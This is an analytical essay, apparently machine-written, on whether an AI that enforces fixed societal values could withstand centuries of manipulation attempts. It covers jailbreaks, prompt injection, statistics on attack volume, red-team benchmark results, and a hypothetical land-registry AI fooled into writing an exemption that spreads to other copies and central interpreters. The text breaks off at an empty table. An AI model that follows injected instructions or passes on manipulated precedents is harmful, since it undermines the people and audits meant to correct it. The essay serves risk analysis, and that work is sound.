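# Cumulative Risk from Centuries of Attempts to Manipulate an AI That Enforces Fixed Values

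## What a value-enforcing AI is and what it would mean for manipulation to succeed

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as a society's governing values, very probably persists for a very long time. Rulers and founders have often wanted to lock in their own arrangements but have rarely succeeded, because they died, their successors disagreed with them, foreign armies invaded, or their own soldiers changed sides. According to a small literature, advanced AI could remove most of these obstacles. An AI does not age, its developers can copy it exactly, and a government that staffs its army, courts and police with AI systems no longer depends on people's loyalty. A value-enforcing AI is an AI system, or an institution run by many AI systems, with the power and the task of keeping a society to fixed values. No such system exists. Whether one could last for centuries depends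 partly on how well it would resist people who try to trick it or argue it out of its task. The risk from these attempts depends on how many people try, how likely each attempt is to work, and what happens after one does.

### The claim that AI could hold values fixed

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper argues that, given AGI, people could store a nuanced specification of values far into the future without loss, for instance by preserving an AI mind that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant, so that later generations could consult it. With enough investment, people could also build institutions out of AGI systems that would pursue those values faithfully until something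 outside stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and armed it, it could last for at least millions of years. The values could be almost anything, such as keeping decisions democratic, preventing anyone from building certain weapons, or having everyone revere a particular religion.

Lock-in depends heavily on two conditions. First, the institution must start with uncontested military and economic superiority, so that no rival can defeat it. Second, it needs a good enough solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only a fairly easy version of that solution. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody has to align a superintelligence. A dominant institution can ban competing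 systems, which leaves it free to use slow and expensive methods. And the AI's values only need to be close to the founders' own.

They argue that long-term stability is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They consider the arguments about storing information and fending off outsiders solid. They are less sure that AI systems would go on executing the original intentions, because although they know of no credible objection to total stability, they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident that stability could last a million years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that much by stagnating completely.

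They define a feature as stable if it has a very high probability of persisting, where the probability is roughly what an observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations would forecast. A claim of lock-in is therefore a claim about cumulative risk. If an institution has a 50% chance of losing its values to a manipulator within three centuries, its values are not locked in for a million years, even if they survive those three centuries.

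The philosopher William MacAskill describes a concrete version in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. In his scenario, a single power dominates the world and wants to fix a constitution in place. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It gives the AGI the means to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police machine to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It stores the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, in many places. From time to time it reloads the original to check whether the working copies, which continue to learn, still hold to their first goals. MacAskill compares this last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

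He adds that a regime would not need all of this on the first day. One that could secure itself for ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure forty more, a process the Forethought essay calls "lock-in escape velocity". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a regime would find it significantly easier to ensure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from people. That is plausible, but AI supporters could be much more loyal than people and still not stay loyal for a million years.

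In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his series of essays on why this century might matter more than any other. He reviewed the obstacles that stopped past rulers from keeping their societies from changing, including death, generational turnover, the limits of surveillance, natural disasters and competition between societies. He judged that technology could reduce nearly all of them and thought competition was the most likely to remain. He considered lock-in a real possibility but was "far from confident" in the reasoning. His list does not include deliberate manipulation of the enforcer.

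The economist Robin Hanson is more hostile, objecting in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that an entity can be immortal and still change its values. He argues that firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values shift a great deal, and that software "consistently rots" even though anyone can copy it perfectly. The analogy is loose, since firms and cities consist of people who come and go, and a dominant institution could put far more effort into preventing drift than any firm does. But he is right that immortality alone does not guarantee stable values.

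### The objection from repeated attempts

An AI that runs a society has to take in inputs such as petitions, lawsuits, tax returns and reports from other machines, and some of these will be attempts to manipulate it. A manipulation attempt is one input, or a connected series of inputs, meant to make the AI act against the values it enforces or to change those values. Suppose that each attempt has only a minute chance of working, but that people with strong reasons to want the rules bent keep trying for centuries. A manipulator who fails can try again, or someone else can, while the AI has to withstand every attempt. As long as the chance per attempt stays above some fixed level, and earlier failures don't make later ones more likely, the chance of at least one success approaches certainty. This is the basis for the objection that the values will not last.

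Other arguments about AI also hold that small risks become serious over a long enough horizon. A critic of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne pointed out that nation-states have conflicting goals and yet do not inevitably destroy one another. They replied that their concern was a failure of alignment over thousands of years, and that on such a timescale nation-states, too, pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe. Finnveden and colleagues come close to raising the objection when they ask how much control a dominant institution would need. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because perhaps some hacks could do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised but would matter much less where it is not.

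### Why perfect copying does not answer it

As far as storage goes, digital values do not wear out. A reader of the forum version of *AGI and Lock-In* asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of any error for a billion years. In the comments, Finnveden worked out an answer using a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. He assumed that the machine stores several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. With one copy, a given bit has about a 0.4% chance of lasting the billion years. With three, nearly every bit survives, but the petabyte still ends up with something like a million errors. With five, the entire petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. Keeping all five copies at each of five separate sites, to protect against earthquakes and staff mistakes, brings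 the total to 25 times the original storage.

The scheme works because the faults are independent. A bit held in five copies is corrupted only if at least three copies flip on the same day, and the chance of that is roughly the cube of the tiny chance that any one copy flips that day.

When someone manipulates an AI system into a wrong decision, its weights are unchanged, its stored copies all match, and its hardware has done every multiplication correctly. The fault lies in how the undamaged system responds to that input. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge more generally that error correction "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". Perfect copying may even make matters worse, because every copy shares any blind spot in the original.

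Wei Dai, commenting on the same forum post in October 2022, gave the example of a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering count, and that turns matter into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure. One of its AIs comes across an argument for a new arrangement that seems twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share, and the new arrangement produces something other than what the founders meant. Nobody has tampered with the stored values, and the AIs believe they are serving them. Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter that reliably blocks every such argument.

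Finnveden broadly agreed about civilisations that want to go on thinking about their values, though he expected competent ones to get most things right with enough precautions. He replied that a civilisation that cared only about stability could be "unreasonably conservative", with most of its AIs doing narrow jobs, a few working on engineering, and none doing anything resembling philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. It also gives only partial protection, because even a narrow job involves judging claims about the world. An AI whose goals are stored in a separate, sealed file that experience can't alter can still believe a forged document and, as a result, act against those goals.

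### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Many people already manipulate AI systems, mostly through jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input from a user that gets an AI to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of hostile instructions that someone places in material the AI reads while doing a task, such as an email or a web page. The user may be innocent, and the attacker may never interact with the AI directly. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *prompt injection* as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, jailbreaks target the rules the model has learned, while prompt injections target the trust boundaries in the software around it.

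In the imagined case, a citizen could jailbreak the AI judge by arguing with it until it sets the constitution aside, or use prompt injection by hiding instructions to the judge in an exhibit.

Prompt injection works because current language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text and predict what comes next. In December 2025 an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes data as commands. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by keeping data and commands separate. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, the official saw a good chance that prompt injection will never get an equally good remedy, because the models have no built-in way to distinguish data from instructions.

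A value-enforcing AI several centuries from now might work on different principles and not have this particular weakness, but any design would have some vulnerability to manipulation. An enforcer has to let evidence and argument change its decisions, or it could not tell a guilty defendant from an innocent one, and a manipulator could exploit this with false evidence or misleading arguments.

### What counts as failure

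Estimating the chance that manipulation succeeds requires a definition of success, and some changes don't count. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution can be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting. An AI that enforces a constitution is therefore still doing its job when citizens amend that constitution by the method it lays down.

Harder cases arise when the AI applies an old rule to a new situation. It will reach conclusions the founders never considered, and a surprising conclusion may still be faithful to their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three grounds for suspicion. The first is that the conclusion flatly contradicts values the founders stated clearly. The second is that an earlier, less informed version of the same AI, given an honest summary of the new reasoning, is confident that it breaks a rule that was never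 to be broken. The third is that the verdict depends on things that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which the AI heard the arguments. This last ground is especially relevant to manipulation, because a manipulator can do little besides choose what the AI hears and when.

Clear failures differ enormously in how far their effects reach. Suppose a constitution forbids any family to own more than 100 hectares of land, and thousands of copies of one AI staff the land registry. A family with a private chapel on its estate wants to own 140 hectares. It submits a petition worded so that the copy handling it approves the purchase.

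That evening the registry shuts the copy down and starts a fresh one from the original. The next morning a neighbour submits a similar request, without whatever made the first petition work, and the fresh copy refuses it. This is a local failure, meaning that manipulation made one running copy misbehave, but the system behaved as before once the registry reset that copy. The family may keep its extra 40 hectares until somebody notices, but the rule itself hasn't changed.

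Now suppose that the copy, before it shut down, also wrote in the registry's case notes that estates with a chapel fall outside the limit. Other copies consult the notes for precedents, so they start approving large estates for anyone with a chapel, even if the family that started this does nothing more. Starting new copies does not fix the problem, because they read the same notes. The failure now persists through something the copies pass to one another, whether a memory, a note or an instruction. An auditor who finds the entry can still correct the failure by deleting the entry and reopening the cases.

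At the third level, the exemption reaches the system's central interpreters. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with complicated values would probably do best to settle their interpretation centrally and have everyone else defer to it, while using several interpreters to avoid relying on just one. Suppose these interpreters see the chapel precedent in hundreds of apparently well-reasoned decisions and accept it. The system then checks its clerks against a reading of the constitution that includes the exemption, so it treats a clerk that refuses a chapel estate as faulty and corrects it. The stored text is unchanged and still says 100 hectares. This is a lasting compromise, meaning a failure that changes what the whole system enforces and that the system does not reverse.

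Only success at the third level refutes a claim of lock-in, and even then the chapel exemption may not be enough. It leaves most of the constitution intact, and founders who wanted only the broad outline of their values to survive might not mind it. Analysts also have to choose how large a change must be before it counts, and two people who choose differently can reach different risk estimates from the same facts.

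The gap between the levels can be very wide. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in a hundred produces a local failure, one local failure in a thousand leaves something behind that other copies pick up, and one of those in a thousand ends in lasting compromise. Then only one attempt in a hundred million gets that far. The objection from repeated attempts sounds strongest when its supporters use the rate of local failure to draw conclusions about the rate of lasting compromise. But the defence should not treat the two one-in-a-thousand rates as fixed. A manipulator who wants lasting compromise will try to raise them by writing material that copies are likely to pass on, or by targeting the interpreters from the start. Lasting compromise can also bypass the intermediate levels. If a manipulator fools a copy that can rewrite the stored originals or command the army, one success may be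 enough. How far resets, voting and supervision would keep these rates low is a separate question.

Today's tests measure almost only the first level. A typical tester gives a model a hostile input, or plants one in a document the model will read, records whether the model does the forbidden thing, and then discards the session. Some tests of AI agents that keep a memory between tasks reach the second level. Nobody has measured the third because no such institution exists, so any figure for it has to come from reasoning about the other two.

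Calling successful manipulation a "failure" also assumes that the enforced values should be kept, which a reader may dispute. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States might bind its AI systems to respect other countries, notes that whatever could lock in a principle like state sovereignty could also lock in malicious ones. Even well-meant values can become a problem if they stay fixed. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled populations that use AI heavily while their norms change, and they highlight value lock-in as a risk when the alignment does not adapt. If the enforced values are cruel or mistaken, manipulation could free the society from them, and the lower the enforcer's failure rate, the less likely that is. But whoever finds an input that works has some say over what the system enforces next,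 and they may want something worse.

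## Counting the attempts and calculating the robustness required

How soon somebody finds an input that manipulates the AI depends partly on how many inputs people try. N is the total number of manipulation attempts over the period for which the founders want their values to hold. Nobody can observe N in advance, but current use of AI systems gives a sense of its scale.

### Hostile use of AI today

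By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article on research at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. At the time ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users. OpenAI announced more than a billion active users at the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The company's consumer product lead puts the number at 1.2 billion in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

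The current number of messages takes some guesswork, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, gives shares and rankings but no daily total. If 1.2 billion users each send as many messages as the 700 million did, the total is a little over 4 billion a day. That is probably too low, because people use the product more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start. The estimate also leaves out every other company's models and all the software that calls a model without a person typing anything.

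Most of this traffic is innocent. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. No AI company appears to publish the share of its traffic that is hostile, so an estimate must rely on public collections of conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled 2,224,629 conversations from six such collections and counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if automatic classifiers scored the user's side above a toxicity threshold. By that test, 110,229 conversations, about 5%, were attempts.

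Toxicity is a crude proxy for manipulation. It may flag someone who swears at a chatbot out of frustration, but it misses someone who politely argues an AI judge out of a rule. Creo and colleagues knew this, but ignored intent because nobody can measure it reliably in real conversations. Their data may also look rather different from ordinary traffic, because it includes about 78,000 conversations from participants at two DEF CON hacker conferences and about 91,000 from a website that encouraged people to share their wildest exchanges with ChatGPT.

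For a rough estimate, suppose that the average conversation contains five messages. The 2.5 billion messages sent each day in 2025 then make 500 million conversations. If 5% of those contain toxic language, that is 25 million hostile conversations a day. If deliberate manipulation is a thousand times rarer than toxic language, the figure falls to 25,000. So a single chatbot in 2025 probably faced between tens of thousands and tens of millions of attempts a day. Most of the people making them wanted something minor, such as a rude joke or an answer the model had refused to give. People who wanted to change the laws they live under would have a much stronger motive to keep trying.

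Prompt injections are harder to count than jailbreaks because attackers leave them in places where an AI might find them. When Google scanned an archive of the public web for them, false detections swamped the results, many of them research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. After sorting the hits, Google found that the malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. At that pace they would triple every year. A single three-month interval is weak evidence about the next decade, let alone the next few centuries, but the rise suggests that the number has not settled.

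The total also depends on what counts as one attempt. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes web pages as an untrusted source of input for AI systems that browse, retrieve and summarise. An attacker may write one hostile page that reaches a million copies of the same AI, and each reading gives the page another chance to work. Identical copies tend to respond alike, so a count of a million attempts would be much too high. But the right count is somewhat more than one, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness and may respond differently to the same page.

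### What would raise or lower the number

Automation could raise N greatly. A program that makes one attempt per second makes 86,400 a day, and twelve such programs make over a million. There are already faint signs of automation on the web. Help Net Security reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains and took this as evidence of organised tooling.

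Attempts are also easy to make. Creo and colleagues compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on a dozen measures of complexity, including vocabulary, predictability and readability. They found almost no difference, even in communities that specialise in jailbreaking, and the attempts did not become more complex over time. They argue that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks become, and conclude that defenders need not prepare for an endless escalation. But defenders may still face many attempts, because nearly anyone can try a jailbreak if it takes no more skill than a normal conversation. The limit also might not apply to an AI that writes attacks, and Creo and colleagues warn that more sophisticated attacks could upset the balance they observed.

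The institution could not see every attempt. A manipulator who has stolen a copy of the AI, or built something very similar, can test inputs in private and submit only one that has already worked on the copy. The institution would then record one attempt, although the manipulator may have tested billions of inputs.

The size of the institution also matters, because an enforcer with a trillion working copies has many more places to attack than one with a thousand. Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to be able to run loyal AI systems that far outnumber all the humans and all the other AIs. Those systems would have to read one another's reports, and each report could carry hostile content that its sender had picked up from outside.

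An institution could reduce N by restricting who may approach the AI or what they may submit. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently conservative institution could keep its AIs away from any type of input that they handle badly. If it couldn't settle a case properly without such input, it would accept a worse decision, as long as that decision was not catastrophic. The land registry, for example, might use a form with boxes only for the size and location of the plot. The family with the chapel could then not submit a cleverly worded petition, but a family with a legitimate reason for an exception couldn't explain it either.

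Surveillance and punishment could also deter people from trying. Finnveden and colleagues think surveillance would take few of a dominant institution's resources and could plausibly be limited to preventing weapons of mass destruction, rival institutions and unauthorised settlement of space. That minimum would leave people free to send the AI as many misleading petitions as they liked. To keep N small, a regime would need to watch its citizens' ordinary dealings with the state, which is much more intrusive. It might not need to if people who had grown up under the rules mostly approved of them. Even then, a small minority with access to automation could produce most of the attempts.

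### Three scenarios

These considerations raise or lower N by large factors, so a single estimate would be misleading. Three scenarios cover a good part of the range.

In the low scenario, the AI faces 1,000 attempts a day for 200 years, or about 7.3 × 10⁷ (73 million) attempts. This rate would fit a regime that lets few people address the AI and punishes anyone who misuses that access. It is well below even the cautious estimate for ChatGPT in 2025.

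The middle scenario has a million attempts a day for 500 years, about 1.8 × 10¹¹ in total. In a world of eight billion people, that is one attempt a day for every 8,000 people. ChatGPT may well have faced that many a day in 2025, so attackers would need persistence but no new technology to reach the total.

The high scenario has a billion attempts a day for 1,000 years, about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ in total. People could hardly write that many themselves, but machines could easily reach that volume, since ChatGPT received more than twice as many messages each day in 2025.

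None of the three scenarios lasts close to the million years that Finnveden and colleagues consider. But N depends only on the rate of attempts multiplied by the time, so a low rate can offset a long period. A thousand attempts a day for a million years comes to 3.7 × 10¹¹, only twice the total in the middle scenario. A regime that kept attempts that rare for a million years would need about the same robustness as one that tolerated a million a day for a thousand years.

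### From one attempt to many

Let p be the per-attempt failure probability, the chance that a single manipulation attempt succeeds. The AI withstands one attempt with probability 1 − p. To get from there to many attempts takes two assumptions. One is that attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of any other. The AI then withstands two attempts with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), just as a coin lands heads twice with probability ½ × ½. The other is that p stays constant for the whole period, so that every factor in the multiplication is the same. Together they give a probability of (1 − p)^N that the AI withstands all N attempts. The cumulative risk, the chance of at least one success, is the remainder:

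cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Both assumptions are doubtful, because manipulators learn from one another's failures and because the AI and its attackers will both change over the centuries. They are still a useful starting point, because the simplest form of the objection from repeated attempts relies on this calculation.

When p is very small, a simpler expression gives nearly the same answer:

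cumulative risk ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

Here e is 2.718..., the base of natural logarithms. The approximation works because (1 − p)^N equals e^(N × ln(1 − p)), and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is tiny. Even when p is as large as one in a hundred, with a hundred attempts, the exact formula gives 63.4% and the approximation gives 63.2%. The gap is negligible at the smaller values of p that matter for lock-in.

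The approximation is also more reliable on a computer. Ordinary software keeps about 16 significant digits, so when p is 10⁻¹⁷ it rounds 1 − p to exactly 1. The exact formula then returns a cumulative risk of zero no matter how many attempts there are. Anyone who checks these figures in a spreadsheet can easily conclude, mistakenly, that the AI is perfectly safe.

The product pN is the expected number of successes, and in the approximation the cumulative risk depends only on pN. If p is one in a billion and there are a billion attempts, the expected number of successes is one and the cumulative risk is 63%. The risk is not 100% because successes fall unevenly. If many such societies existed, some would suffer two or three successful attempts and over a third would suffer none. With the same number of attempts, the cumulative risk rises to 99.995% if p is ten times larger and falls to 9.5%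 if p is ten times smaller.

So a hundredfold increase in p is enough to go from probable survival to near-certain failure. That is a narrow range compared with the uncertainty about p or N for a future AI. Someone who is unsure of pN by a factor of a million, and has no reason to think it is close to one, should expect the true cumulative risk to be either very low or very high, without knowing which. An intermediate estimate such as 50% would mostly reflect that uncertainty.

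A failure rate of one in a billion attempts is fairly safe in the low scenario, where the cumulative risk is 7%. The middle scenario has about 180 expected successful manipulations, and the high scenario has one every day for a thousand years.

The severity of those successes depends on what p measures. The formula works for both local failures and lasting compromise, provided that p and the cumulative risk refer to the same outcome. In the illustrative figures for the land registry, one attempt in a hundred produced a local failure and one in a hundred million ended in lasting compromise. Two safeguards would account for that difference if each stopped 999 of every thousand local failures that reached it, which is much better than most institutions manage. Even so, the 73 million attempts of the low scenario would produce about ten local failures a day and a 52% risk of lasting compromise.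 In the middle and high scenarios, lasting compromise would be almost certain.

### The largest failure rate the founders could tolerate

The calculation can also run backwards. Suppose the founders decide how much cumulative risk they will accept, and call that amount ε. Setting 1 − e^(−pN) equal to ε gives e^(−pN) = 1 − ε. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by N gives the largest tolerable p:

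p ≈ −ln(1 − ε) / N

For a small ε, −ln(1 − ε) is very nearly ε. When ε is 1%, for example, it is 0.01005. The founders can therefore just divide the risk they accept by the number of attempts they expect.

| Scenario | Number of attempts (N) | Largest p for 1% risk | Largest p for 10% risk | Largest p for 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 1,000 a day for 200 years | 7.3 × 10⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
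| Middle: a million a day for 500 years | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| High: a billion a day for 1,000 years | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With a 1% limit, the AI could fail at most once in about 7 billion attempts in the low scenario, once in 18 trillion in the middle one, and once in 36 quadrillion (3.6 × 10¹⁶) in the high one.

The choice of ε matters far less than the choice of scenario. Founders who accept a 50% risk instead of 1% can tolerate a p that is 69 times larger, while moving from the low scenario to the high one makes the tolerable p five million times smaller. Even founders who accept a 99% chance that someone would eventually succeed would need a p below about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the high scenario, which is stricter than what founders who accept only a 1% risk would need in the low one.

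This holds for cumulative risks of 1% or more. Founders who wanted a risk of one in a million would need a p ten thousand times smaller than for 1%, so their choice of ε would affect the required p about as much as the number of attempts does. A high ε is also less useful than the table suggests, because values that a manipulator has an even chance of changing are not locked in. The 1% column, or perhaps a stricter limit, is the relevant one for a claim of lock-in.

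Because the cumulative risk depends only on the product of p and N, cutting attempts from a million a day to a thousand reduces it as much as making the AI a thousand times harder to fool. If p is difficult to reduce, founders who are serious about lock-in would have a strong incentive to isolate their AI from the people it governs. But restricting access is this effective only if the attempts it prevents are as dangerous as the ones that remain. Strict rules might mostly deter casual attempts, which had almost no chance of succeeding, and leave the determined, well-funded manipulators who account for nearly all of the risk.

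### Comparison with cryptographic keys

Cryptographic keys already achieve failure rates as low as those in the table. A key is a secret number that unlocks encrypted data or proves who sent a message. A random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a single guess succeeds with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Someone who used every attempt in the high scenario to guess one such key would have roughly one chance in 10²⁴ of finding it.

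Much shorter secrets would be enough. Seven random lowercase letters have about 8 billion possible combinations, which meets the 1% requirement in the low scenario, and twelve have nearly 10¹⁷, which meets it in the high one. A figure of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ is therefore not unusual by the standards of password security. Cryptographers prefer far longer keys because attackers who obtain encrypted data can often test guesses on their own machines without being locked out after a few mistakes. A manipulator with a stolen copy of the AI would have the same advantage.

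The designers of an encryption key know how many values it could have. If they choose one at random, every value is equally likely, so they can calculate the chance of a correct guess without testing. A guess with 127 of the 128 bits right fails in the same way as one that is completely wrong, so the guesser never learns whether they are getting close. If the encryption method has no flaw and an attacker can only guess, skill doesn't improve the chance that each guess is right.

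Persuasion has none of these properties. Nobody has a list of the inputs that would make an AI judge set the constitution aside, or knows whether there are none or billions. Manipulators choose the inputs that seem most promising rather than drawing at random from all possible strings of text, almost all of which are gibberish. If the AI wavers or grants part of a request, they learn where to push next. So p depends on who makes the attempts as well as on the AI. A judge that is practically immune to the general public might still be quite vulnerable to a team of specialists.

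An AI that enforces values also has a harder job than a lock, because it has to stay open to evidence and argument, while a lock can reject everything except one exact string. Designers could make the AI refuse more, but past some point it would be ignoring the cases to which the founders' values apply more than enforcing those values.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found ways to jailbreak every frontier model it had tested. For some models, the time a jailbreak took had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Time is a sensible measure of resistance here only because the testers make progress as they work, whereas a person guessing at a 128-bit key is practically no closer to it after seven hours.

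Davies also found that a model's general capability was only weakly correlated with its resistance, accounting for about a tenth of the variation. He attributed the gains in safety to engineering effort rather than greater intelligence. An AI clever enough to run a society may therefore not be correspondingly hard to fool. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, expects no final fix for prompt injection, because both the models and the content they read keep changing.

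An institution could still use cryptography for part of its defence, for example by refusing any change to the stored constitution that lacked a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Forging the signature would be about as hard as guessing the key, and persuasive skill would not help. A manipulator might do better to steal the key or deceive whoever holds it. Some manipulators would not need the key. The family with the chapel needed only a favourable reading of the existing text, and a signature cannot show whether a reading is correct.

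## What attack success rates are measured today

To keep the risk over the whole period to 1%, the founders need a p between one in 7 billion and one in 36 quadrillion, depending on the scenario. The closest available measurement of p is the attack success rate, which is the share of hostile inputs or test scenarios in which an attack works. AI developers now publish these rates for many of their models, but the rates depend heavily on the test. The same model can fail 0.1% of the time on one test and 57% on another.

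### How testers arrive at a rate

A prompt injection test starts with a task, a simulated environment and an outcome that must not happen. For example, an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) has to summarise an inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. The testers run the agent, and a short program can then check whether it forwarded the messages. When the outcome is harder to check, developers often have another AI model grade the transcript. The grader also makes mistakes, and if it misjudges one transcript in a thousand, it can't reliably measure a failure rate far below that.

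The testers also decide how many attempts the attacker gets and how to count the successes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operates a computer through its screen. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario, so the attack success rate was 0.07% of attempts but 14% of scenarios. The rate per attempt is closer to p, while the rate per scenario is closer to what a persistent attacker cares about.

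Some tests replay a fixed set of old attacks against each new model. This takes little effort and makes models easy to compare, but Anthropic warns that it can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist every established attack and still fail against a new one. Other tests use an adaptive attacker, either a person or another AI, that revises the attack based on how the model responds.

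Finally, the testers can switch safeguards on or off. Anthropic's safeguards include probes that check incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it, and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on an OpenAI model released in November, shows how much such safeguards matter. An early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening when the surrounding classifiers were off, but every version with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

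### A public competition and the benchmark built from it

Much of the best data comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. It designed a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, and several developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model. The concealment requirement is relevant to lock-in because an institution can't reverse a manipulation that nobody has noticed.

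Even so, 272,000 attacks is few compared with the three scenarios. A value-enforcing AI would face that many in nine months in the low scenario and in six and a half hours in the middle one. The competition also spread its attacks over 13 models, or about 21,000 each.

Gray Swan turns the attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. For the version in Anthropic's September card, Gray Swan removed duplicates and selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. They cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, and an attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The figures were 0.4% and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and 0.6%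 and 6.5% for the earlier Fable 5. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. The Claude models ran without their safeguards against prompt injection, whereas some of the others may have had theirs on.

The 0.1% is rounded up from 0.07%, or five successes in 7,124 runs, according to Anthropic's breakdown. If the runs were independent, that count is compatible with a true rate of about 0.02% to 0.16%, though this range applies only to this set of attacks. The figure also describes a model that Anthropic has since replaced with a newer version, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

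Measured attack success rates depend heavily on which attacks are tested, so a founder could be misled by treating one as a fixed property of the AI. In July, The Decoder reported that Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. Within six weeks, by September, the figure had risen to 4.8%, and Fable 5's had risen from 2.8% to 6.5%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the ones it reported. It had also started running the test with classifiers that hand some requests to an older model, but found that this did not make the models less robust on this benchmark. The new attacks and scenarios probably account for most of the increase.

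The benchmark may also understate how vulnerable the models are. Models that were targets in the competitions tend to do worse on it, because participants tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes comparisons between models fair, but it means the attacks came from people who had never tried them on the models being tested. People trying to manipulate an AI that had enforced a constitution for 200 years would tailor their attacks to that AI.

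### Attackers that adapt

Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which improves through search, trial-and-error training and human insight. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then used it to make 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the newer ones. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in Anthropic's September tests, with each model's extended reasoning switched on.

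| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
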